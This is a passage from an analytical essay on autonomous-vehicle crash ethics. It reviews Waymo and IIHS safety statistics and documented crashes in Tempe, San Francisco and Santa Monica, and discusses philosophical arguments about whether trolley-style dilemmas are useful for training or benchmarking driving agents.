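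Between zero and 16 of the 78 crashes involved a forced choice. Even if none did, 78 crashes are too few to establish that forced choices are extremely rare. If 3.8 per cent of serious crashes involved one, a sample of 78 would still contain none about one time in 20. The sample also leaves out any emergency in which the car chose well and nobody was injured.

### Replacing the driver in a fatal crash

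Researchers can also reconstruct a real crash in a simulator and replace a human driver with self-driving software. In 2021, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo did this for 72 fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They ran 91 simulations, replacing one human driver in each with Waymo's software.

In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and no collision occurred. This result is almost guaranteed by design, since the software does not run red lights or drive drunk. The other 39 simulations are more informative because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 82 per cent of those collisions and made another 10 per cent less severe. In the remaining 8 per cent, another vehicle struck the car from behind, much as in the original crash.

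Only about four of the 39 responses ended in a crash that the car's last-second manoeuvre made less severe but did not prevent. If the original crashes contained dilemmas, most of those dilemmas disappeared when the car drove differently beforehand. Scanlon and colleagues stress ordinary habits such as keeping to the speed limit and leaving a safe gap, but their totals do not separate the effect of those habits from the effect of earlier braking. They also worked for the company whose software they were testing, and they had to reconstruct speeds and positions from police records.

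Braking earlier does not always help. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo compares its software with a model of a reference driver in more than 13,000 test scenarios. One new release slowed down in situations where the previous release would have passed, and it had more simulated collisions. Waymo still judged that the new release met the acceptance criteria. A car that slows to avoid one conflict can remain in the way of another, as the Phoenix crash also suggests.

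### How the fleets compare with human drivers

The largest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh and colleagues (2026) compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in the same areas and years. For human drivers, they used crashes that the police had recorded. Waymo has to report even trivial bumps, so they read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

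According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles met that standard. Collision Repair Mag gives the total for human drivers as 900,509 crashes over about 222 billion miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

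Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer would have changed the result greatly. The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo did not yet operate.

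Errors in the data could push the overall result either way. People fail to report many crashes that a reasonable person would report, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Conversely, Waymo's descriptions may omit facts that would have led a reader to count the crash. Jang found this in a similar exercise covering all operators, where 18 per cent of crashes with an airbag deployment failed the reasonable-person test because the description never mentioned the airbag. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains more broadly that data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Neither underreporting nor omitted facts looks like a big enough problem to erase a threefold difference.

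Waymo's own research has found similar results. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Jang, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly. An earlier study used insurance claims, which do not depend on anyone calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids.

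Comparing injuries can make driverless taxis look safer than they are, because they often carry nobody. About 52 per cent of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty car. Among crashes serious enough for the comparison, somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of those involving self-driving cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied self-driving cars, their figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. Empty cars may also inflate Waymo's estimate that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They cannot explain the company's figure of 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, because a pedestrian can be hurt whether or not the taxi has a passenger.

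These studies provide little evidence about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so fewer than one death would be expected in 50 million miles. The studies also do not record what options the software had in each crash, and a fleet could reach these crash rates without any policy on whom to hit.

### Tempe and San Francisco

The best-known self-driving crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her previous movement, so it failed to predict that she was crossing. It identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds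 before the impact but then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had built in the delay to prevent false alarms. The human operator had been looking at a phone.

At about 44 mph (71 km/h), a car covers 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking would have stopped this one in about 24 metres. It was still about 24 metres away 1.2 seconds before the impact, so full braking at that point would have removed nearly all of its speed, if the brakes had acted without delay. The car needed to recognise that something was crossing its path and slow down, and a policy for choosing between victims would not have helped it do either.

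In an October 2023 crash in San Francisco, a driverless car's harmful decision came after the collision. According to Understanding AI, a human driver hit a woman, throwing her in front of the car, which was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise later told regulators that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

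The car may have had very few options when it first braked. Once it had stopped, it had as much time as it needed and could have stayed where it was without hurting anyone further. An agent trained on single crash decisions would never encounter this situation, because each training episode ends at the impact.

A rule against moving after a collision would not be enough either. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked hard, ran over his foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. Here, staying put was harmful. To tell this case from the one in San Francisco, where moving was the dangerous choice, the car would have to know where the injured person was.

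### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned a corner and passed a line of five vehicles waiting in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road from between two of them. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but hit her with its front right side. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

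Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that, according to Waymo, the car had slowed to 6 mph by the time it hit the child. The company added that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

This scene looks more like a standard crash dilemma than most, with a child in the road and a line of cars on one side. But at 17 mph a car needs less room to stop than to swerve, so braking was probably the best last-second response.

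The car's earlier choice of speed mattered more. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. This car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the reduction was 17² − 6², or 253. If it had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the girl at any starting speed up to √253, or 15.9 mph. The crash took place about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. If Waymo's figures are right, the car would probably have avoided hitting her at that limit, 2 mph slower than it was going.

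Waymo's comparison with a human driver seems to begin when the girl appears, with both drivers going at the same speed. It therefore leaves out the possibility that a careful human would have been driving more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school and how many children were about. Neither agency has reached a final conclusion.

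### From a truck into a van

Some cars do hit one hazard while avoiding another. *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) mentions a collision in Dallas in which a taxi run by Avride, an Uber partner, merged into a van while avoiding a truck. That description makes the crash sound like a forced choice between the truck and the van.

The regulator, NHTSA, however, listed 16 Avride crashes in the notice that opened its investigation in May 2026 and wrote that each involved the system's competence at tasks such as changing lanes and responding to other vehicles. NHTSA's later *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* puts the number at 21 and refers to failures to yield to road users travelling close by in the next lane. The obvious alternative was to slow down behind the truck, let the van pass and then change lanes, but the public descriptions do not establish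 whether there was time. Each of these cars had a safety monitor, but only one of the 16 crashes included a record of the monitor trying to intervene.

An agent trained on forced choices might learn from this scene that hitting a van is better than hitting a truck, but learning to check the next lane before moving into it would be more useful.

### Five assumptions of the simulated dilemmas

Critics have long argued that the dilemmas are unrealistic. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) lists the usual complaints, including that the dilemmas offer only two choices and rest on an implausible premise. It also warns that the trolley problem is so easy to attack that critics can use its faults to dismiss all research on the ethics of self-driving cars. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* acknowledges that its own scenes largely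 exaggerate the moral decisions these cars will face, and recommends studying everyday ones, such as how aggressively to overtake.

The crashes above allow a more specific comparison with scenes like the 200 that Mbrice and colleagues wrote:

| Assumption | What happened in the documented crashes |
|---|---|
| The outcome of each action is known | In Santa Monica, the injury depended on a difference of a few miles per hour. |
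| The options are fixed | The Avride taxi could change lanes, brake or possibly wait, and the options changed from second to second. |
| The car knows who is in each path | The Uber software never settled on what Herzberg was. The Cruise car drove off with a woman underneath it. |
| The car had no earlier chance to slow down | The Uber car had more than four seconds before its software identified a collision. The Waymo in Santa Monica had just left a school. |
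| There is one decision | In San Francisco and Scottsdale, much of the harm came from what the car did after its first response. |

The third assumption fails even when a human helps. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in another state whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered no, although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. A simulated scene would have supplied the fact that the worker got wrong.

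Some of the assumptions hold in some crashes. The Waymo that met the wrong-way SUV in Los Angeles had little reason to slow down earlier. The Machine Record also describes a Waymo in Miami Beach that had already stopped when a passenger car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into the Waymo. The Waymo had done everything it could and had no choice left to make. Schäffner (2020) compares crash algorithms with both trolley cases and ordinary accidents, and finds similarities and differences in who decides, how the decision is structured and what results. Since designers settle a car's response in advance, it is reasonable to plan for a rare crash, even if the standard dilemmas are poor models of it.

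### Why a rare choice can still matter

A choice that almost no single car ever faces can still come up often across a large fleet. Suppose that one in every 1,000 police-reportable crashes is a real forced choice. That figure is invented, since no count exists, but it makes the arithmetic simple. At Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles:

| Distance | Police-reportable crashes | Forced choices |
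|---|---|---|
| 50 million miles (Waymo, in the IIHS study) | 64 | 0.06 |
| 200 million miles (Waymo's total by February 2026) | 256 | 0.26 |
| 222 billion miles (human drivers, in the IIHS study) | 284,000 | 284 |

Waymo would probably have faced no forced choices in its first 200 million miles. Self-driving cars would have faced 284 if they had driven all the human miles in the IIHS comparison. The lack of clear examples so far is therefore weak evidence that none will appear later.

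Cars running the same software would tend to respond to those 284 emergencies in the same way, whereas human drivers would respond in many different ways. A flaw in the software's policy would therefore recur wherever conditions were similar. A policy that never swerved left, like the one in Mbrice and colleagues' experiment, would be wrong in every crash where swerving left was the right response.

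The same multiplication applies to ordinary driving. If a fleet's software shifted 1 per cent of those 284,000 crashes from one group of road users to another, for example by passing cyclists a little too closely, it would change who is involved in about 2,840 crashes. That is ten times the number of forced choices in this example, although the average forced choice would probably be more serious.

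## Philosophical arguments about what a dilemma can teach or test

Forced choices may be useful for thinking about self-driving cars even if they almost never happen on real roads. Philosophers have long used unrealistic cases to find out which features of an act matter morally. Researchers in machine ethics also use such cases to test programs, by counting how often a program gives the expected answer. Each use needs its own justification, and much of the dispute comes from people treating an argument about one use as an argument about the other.

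### Scoring a program against a dilemma

LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that using dilemmas as benchmarks misuses them. A benchmark is a set of data plus a measure of how well a program does on it. This works well for photographs because somebody knows what each picture shows, so a score of 85 per cent means that the program labelled 85 per cent of them correctly. In machine ethics, the data are often people's answers to dilemmas, and the score measures how closely the program matches those answers.

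Philosophers describe a dilemma, note the reaction it provokes, and then vary the details until the reaction changes, which gives a clue to what people care about. Most people would turn a trolley away from five people and towards one, but would not push a man in front of it to save the same five. According to LaCroix, a philosopher can conclude at most that if someone's intuitions are roughly like this, then a certain principle explains them. That is a hypothesis about where the intuitions come from, and it leaves open whether turning the trolley is right.

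He then claims that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. A benchmark needs right answers, so researchers substitute the answers people gave in a survey. The resulting score measures only agreement with those people. Similarly, the score on the 200 scenes by Mbrice and colleagues measures only agreement with whoever wrote the codebook.

Someone who thinks there are no moral facts might reply that agreement with people is the closest anyone can get to measuring ethics. LaCroix grants this, but he complains that researchers usually present a fact about public opinion as if it were a fact about ethics. He expects this confusion to grow as the benchmarks become established, especially in industry, where a company could call its car ethical because it did well on a set of trolley problems.

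The weakest step in the argument is the claim that dilemmas have no right answer. Foot thought it obvious what her tram driver should do, and was puzzled about why the judge's case seems so different. People also disagree about many questions that have right answers, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a dilemma lacks one. But the argument requires only the weaker premise that nobody has established the answers securely enough to mark a program against them, which seems true of most of the choices in the training scenes.

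LaCroix accepts some uses of dilemmas. They can raise new questions, and they can serve as a proxy for something else if they represent it and the researchers know what they are measuring. He notes that if philosophers had settled on utilitarianism, dilemmas could check whether a program followed it. A codebook test can similarly check whether an agent follows a rule, even if people disagree about whether the rule is right. For example, the 42.5 per cent scored by the agent trained on human feedback is evidence about whether it follows the casualty rule.

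### How planning for a crash differs from standing at a switch

Other critics accept that philosophers learn something from trolley cases but doubt that it carries over to cars. In 2016, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids described three differences between the two. A lone bystander at the switch has to decide in an instant, while engineers, companies and regulators plan a car's response together, long in advance. Trolley cases also leave out responsibility. Basl and Behrends summarise this point in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* by saying that the person at the switch will not be liable for either choice, but a car's makers may be. Finally, the bystander knows what will happen on each track, while the outcomes of a car's options are uncertain. Nyholm and Smids consider reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known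 outcomes.

The difference in planning is probably the least damaging of the three, because a philosopher can easily write it into a case. Frances Kamm did so in 1996 with a self-driving ambulance, which Nyholm (2023) describes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. Someone must program the ambulance in advance either to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it runs over pedestrians on the way, or never to run over pedestrians. Nyholm now thinks comparing trolleys and cars is almost certain to be useful, since even listing the differences helps clarify what matters in a real crash.

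Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, would rather treat crash ethics as risk management, in which a car compares the expected harm of its options. This suits a machine that constantly works with probabilities, and it applies to all driving, but it still leaves moral questions. In one of Goodall's examples, a self-driving car is in the middle lane between a large lorry and a small car. It minimises total risk by moving towards the small car, because a crash with it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, lorry drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without having been consulted.

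Goodall also considers dilemmas useful for checking the formula. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises harm will always hit the one with the helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Most people would find this unfair to the rider who took precautions. The case may never occur, but it shows that minimising harm alone can penalise people for being careful, and the same unfairness could appear on a smaller scale in ordinary traffic.

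Johannes Himmelreich goes further in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), arguing that the assumptions behind trolley cases are in tension with one another. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, explains that a dilemma is unlikely at speeds low enough for a car to make a meaningful choice, and that at speeds high enough for a dilemma the car is unlikely to have the control to choose. The braking and swerving distances worked out earlier largely support this at town speeds but not at 100 km/h, where a car has some 25 metres in which it can no longer stop but can still steer.

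Himmelreich wants philosophers to study everyday situations instead, such as how hard to brake at a crossing when someone on the kerb might step out. Cars face that choice constantly, and it involves a conflict between the pedestrian's safety and everyone else's time. Unlike in a dilemma, doing the safest thing every time would make the car nearly useless.

### What an unrealistic case can establish

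Keeling grants these critics, for the sake of argument, their main factual claim, that no self-driving car will ever meet a trolley problem. He thinks the cases can still be relevant, because a case can teach us something without ever happening. He compares them to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law describes many real gases well. He argues that a simplified case can similarly show how one feature of an act affects whether it is permissible.

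Keeling argues against a claim in a 2019 paper by Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. He takes this to mean that only harm matters morally, and tests it on two cases. Foot's tram driver may steer towards one person to save five, but a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Both acts kill one person and save five, so something other than the amount of harm must explain why only the first is permissible.

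He then applies the test to a driving case in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcycle will hit the crowd and kill people. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but knock the motorcycle off course. If only harm mattered, the car would have to ram the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because by braking it would allow deaths rather than cause one.

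This argument is a strong reply to anyone who holds that only harm counts, but it's doubtful that De Freitas and colleagues do, since a "main safety goal" leaves room for other considerations. It works better against the casualty-counting rewards in the training experiments, which leave out everything else. It also answers Nassim JafariNaimi's objection, reported by Nyholm, that trolley dilemmas reduce ethics to numbers, because Foot keeps the numbers constant in her cases to show what else matters.

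The comparison with gases is less secure, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal one and know roughly when the law stops working, while nobody can measure how far a real crash departs morally from a trolley case. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 1988 that a feature can make a difference in one pair of cases without making the same difference everywhere. The distinction between causing and allowing harm may be an example. It is a defense for a car that brakes while a motorcycle slides past it, but on Foot's account it is no defense for a car that stays in its lane and runs down three people, since that car kills them.

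The intuitions may also be unreliable. Keeling uses Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm to illustrate what trolley cases can contribute to design. Roughly, the principle permits an act that saves several people even if it also kills one, but forbids killing someone merely as a means of saving the others. A car could then turn away from five pedestrians even if the turn killed someone on the pavement, but it could not drive its own passenger into a runaway car to stop that car from hitting the five. The principle fits most people's refusal to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. But the psychologist Joshua Greene found that a majority would pull a switch to drop the same man onto the tracks through a trapdoor, which equally uses him as a means. Many people may be responding to the physical push, which hardly seems to be what makes killing wrong. If so, a principle drawn from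 their reactions could reflect a prejudice rather than a moral insight.

### Adding probabilities and liability

Most of the supposed differences between trolley cases and car crashes are details that the trolley cases leave out, and Basl and Behrends point out that a philosopher can add them. A case might include a switch that has an 80 per cent chance of working, or a law that makes the person who pulls it pay compensation. *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Lawlor, 2022) adds responsibility in this way. It assumes that a bystander should divert the trolley, but still concludes that a car should not swerve to avoid someone unless it can do so without putting others at risk. Davnall based similar advice on the grip of tyres, while Lawlor bases it on how moral and legal responsibilities fall on different people.

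Keeling has a more ambitious answer about risk. On the standard model of a risky decision, the car should choose the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

Each ωᵢ is a way the world might be, such as the pedestrian stepping out or staying put. The car's credence in it is cr(ωᵢ), xᵢ is the outcome of the action in that world, and u is the moral value of the outcome. He argues that trolley cases help to decide what u should include, such as harm, fairness or the difference between killing and letting die. That question is the same whether or not the outcomes are certain, and designers must answer it before they can calculate an expected value.

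This answer is only half right, because the formula also needs to know how much each consideration counts. Suppose a death that the car allows has a value of −1 and a death that it causes has a value of −k. In the motorcyclist case, with five people in the crowd, the car may brake as long as k is at least 5. Now suppose it could deflect the motorcycle with a lighter touch that has only a 10 per cent chance of killing the rider:

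| | If k = 10 | If k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and allow five deaths | −5 | −5 |
| Touch the motorcycle | −1 | −10 |

The car should touch the motorcycle if k is 10 and brake if k is 100. Both values fit the verdict in the original case, where the rider's death was certain. So that verdict can show that killing is worse than letting die, but not how much worse, and a car that acts on probabilities needs a measure of how much worse it is.

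Following Basl and Behrends, a researcher could find out by varying the probability. If people stopped approving of the lighter touch once the rider's risk of death passed 20 per cent, k would be 25. This assumes that people's choices under risk are consistent, and there is good evidence that they often aren't. Roff cites a counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take a guaranteed million dollars over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But when offered an 11 per cent chance of one million or a 10 per cent chance of five million, the same people tend to choose the chance of five million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million removed from each option, so no set of values can explain both choices. Surveys about risky crashes could easily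 produce the same kind of contradiction.

### From a principle to a training set

A principle about what matters morally does not by itself determine which scenes to use in training. Keeling separates a criterion of rightness, which explains why an act is right, from a decision procedure, a method for choosing acts. A utilitarian can think that only welfare matters and still advise people to be honest and grateful rather than to calculate, since following that advice may produce more welfare. Likewise, trolley cases might contribute to the criterion of rightness without supplying the car's decision procedure.

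Keeling criticises philosophers who use trolley cases to derive instructions for cars. One of them, Derek Leben, proposed that a car compare everyone's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and choose the one that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Keeling objects that the car may not even know how many people are involved, let alone how likely each is to survive. He also accepts Himmelreich's point that explicit rules of this kind do not fit the way engineers build cars, which relies on neural networks. He calls these objections "decisive" against using trolley cases as inputs to crash algorithms. His defence of the trolley problem, one of the most thorough in this field, therefore gives little support to training agents on it.

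The point about neural networks is weaker now that designers can use reinforcement learning to express a rule as a reward and train a network on it. The difficulty now lies more in how that training affects the rest of the car's driving. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants half of the training data to consist of unavoidable crashes. The other wants to leave such crashes out, because time spent on them could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes. The programmers disagree about an ethical question that a judgment about a trolley case cannot resolve.

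Some invented numbers show how it could go:

| Deaths across a fleet | Trained on ordinary driving | Half of training on dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary crashes | 100 | 110 |
| In two forced choices between five people and one | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 110 | 112 |

The fleet that hits the larger group in both dilemmas still kills fewer people overall. Its designers have followed the principle of saving the most lives, even though its choice in each dilemma seems to violate it. If there were four dilemmas instead of two, this fleet would kill 120 people and the other 114, and the programmer who wanted to train on dilemmas would be right. The best training programme therefore depends partly on how common dilemmas are, which nobody has counted.

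This argument depends on the assumption that practice on dilemmas makes the rest of the driving worse. It applies less to a separate emergency component, like the one built by Mbrice and colleagues, which does not change the ordinary driving software. But that component has to detect correctly when a crash is unavoidable. If it takes over when the car could still have stopped, it will select a victim in an avoidable crash.

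### From popular preference to justification

Designers could avoid choosing a principle by asking the public. According to Keeling, Himmelreich thinks that trolley cases are about an individual's moral choice, when society really faces a political one. People disagree about morality, so any single theory will seem wrong to many of them, and cars need rules that most people can accept.

Keeling agrees that a solution has to be widely acceptable but argues that this is not enough. If it were, people's preferences would completely determine what cars should do, however cruel the result. He also doubts that moral argument and public acceptance are at odds. The case for laws against theft and murder, for example, is largely moral, and almost everyone accepts those laws.

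The Moral Machine team makes the practical argument that people will not buy cars whose choices they reject. This is a good reason to find out what people think. It also justifies a compromise with public opinion, but as with any compromise, the justification lies in the results, so the argument would equally justify compromising with a prejudice.

A more direct argument treats popularity as evidence of truth. In 1785, the mathematician Condorcet proved that if each voter is independently more likely than not to pick the better of two options, a majority vote in a large group will almost certainly be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 49 per cent of the time, that falls to about 2 per cent. The theorem helps only if people are already known to be fairly good judges of the question.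 It also requires their errors to be independent, which they are not when people share a culture's prejudices about homeless people or large people, so surveying a million more of them would make the result look more certain without making it more reliable.

A vote can also confer legitimacy without being correct, as an election does. But a legislature debates its decisions in public, answers for them afterwards and works within constitutional rights. Nyholm describes a related complaint from the philosopher John Harris, that decisions about life and death should come from slow legal and moral deliberation, not from gut reactions to cartoons. Harris also objects to cars that target some people rather than others, since a machine would then in effect be condemning people to death. The German ban on weighing personal characteristics came from the kind of process he has in mind. It may be mistaken,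 but its drafters gave reasons that others can challenge.

Training an agent on preferences skips this step. Roff asks whether researchers want to model moral dilemmas or solve them, and observes that surveys can only model them. An optimising algorithm needs someone to specify in advance what counts as right. If that specification is a set of survey answers, the agent may learn them perfectly, but whether anyone should act on them is still an open question.

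### Testing common sense instead

In 2021, De Freitas and a new group of co-authors proposed testing a self-driving car's common sense directly, as part of testing whether it follows the rules of the road. People who pass a driving test are assumed to have enough common sense to cope with situations the test did not cover, but the same can't yet be assumed of a self-driving car. Like the moral dilemmas, the proposed test would present a car with a revealing situation, but without the unavoidable deaths.

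For example, a ball might roll out from between parked cars, and a sensible driver would slow down because a child may be running after it. Or a broken-down van might block the lane, and a sensible driver would check for oncoming traffic, then cross the solid line to get past. These tests have clear advantages over trolley problems. The situations are common, examiners can stage them with dummies, and nearly everyone agrees about what a good driver would do. If a car failed, its makers would also learn about something they could fix.

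The tests still require value judgements. The examiner must decide how much the car should slow for the ball, and whether to deduct marks if it brakes so hard that a following driver nearly hits it. A car that waits behind the van for ten minutes is safe and legal, and failing it implies that the other drivers' time is worth some risk. LaCroix's objection also applies, since a score for common sense measures agreement with what sensible people would do. The objection is weaker here because people agree much more widely, and because an examiner can check some of the answers against crash records.

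### Correct conduct and ethical conduct

Even if a car passed every such test, a philosopher could still ask whether its behaviour was ethical or merely correct. The philosopher James Moor's 2006 distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents helps with this question. An implicit ethical agent, such as an aircraft's autopilot, behaves well because its designers built it to avoid bad outcomes. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and works out what to do from them. Moor reserved the term "full ethical agent" for beings such as adult humans, who can justify their judgements and whom we normally credit with consciousness, intentions and free will.

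Most of the trained agents are implicit. Li and Okhrin's agent learned under a limit on risk, but the finished policy only turns positions and speeds into manoeuvres. The agent trained on human feedback no longer uses the reward model once training ends. Ecoffet and Lehman's grid agent is closer to explicit, because it combines the votes of different moral theories at every step. De Moura and colleagues' planner is also closer, because it calculates the harm to each person before it acts. But that planner accelerated towards two pedestrians for the sake of equality, so an explicit agent does not necessarily behave better than an implicit one.

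Correct behaviour may also lack sensitivity to reasons. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives honest change only because it is good for business. He does the right thing, but he would stop if cheating paid. Something similar can happen with a car. Suppose that every school in its training data had a yellow sign, and that it learned to slow down for the sign rather than for the children. It will drive past a school at full speed when a storm has blown the sign down.

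Varying one feature at a time would expose this fault, which is the purpose of the relevance test. But acting for a reason involves recognising when a stronger reason outweighs it, as well as reacting to the right feature. Roff notes that trolley cases assume a decision-maker who understands concepts, can tell when a serious duty overrides a trivial rule, and can weigh goods that have no common scale. She wrote in 2018 that this was far beyond any AI system. Language models can now discuss such considerations fluently, but the erratic answers that Lu and colleagues got from their "rational" version of GPT-4o suggest that a model can do this without choosing consistently. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* proposes a more modest approach, in which an agent learns from feedback on particular cases which facts give rise to which duties,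 and then pursues its task within those duties.

One could argue that it doesn't matter whether a car is sensitive to reasons or just well trained, because a pedestrian is equally safe either way if the car stops for her. Airbags, similarly, aren't expected to have good intentions. Roff calls it absurd to give a car a moral obligation not to kill, but not at all absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives. Keeling's distinction between criteria and procedures also supports this view. If an act is right because of features such as its consequences or its fairness, the car can arrive at it by any method that works.

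A counterargument is that good conduct in tests doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere, and that people rely on reasons when the rules don't cover a situation. Pulling over after a collision is usually a good idea because it protects people from further crashes, but the Cruise car in San Francisco pulled over with a woman trapped underneath it. A human driver who knew she was there would have seen at once that the rule's purpose, protecting people, was a reason to stay put. The car's main failure was that it did not know where she was, but even a car that had known would have needed some way to set the usual rule aside. Engineers can add an exception for that case afterward, but they can't add one for every case in advance.

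An injured person can also reasonably demand to know why the car did what it did. Telling her that the action had the highest probability under the policy is accurate, but it gives her no reasons that she could accept or dispute. The car's makers can give reasons for the car if they chose the policy on grounds they are prepared to defend in public. They would struggle to defend a policy learned from two people's preferences if they could not explain why it never swerves left.
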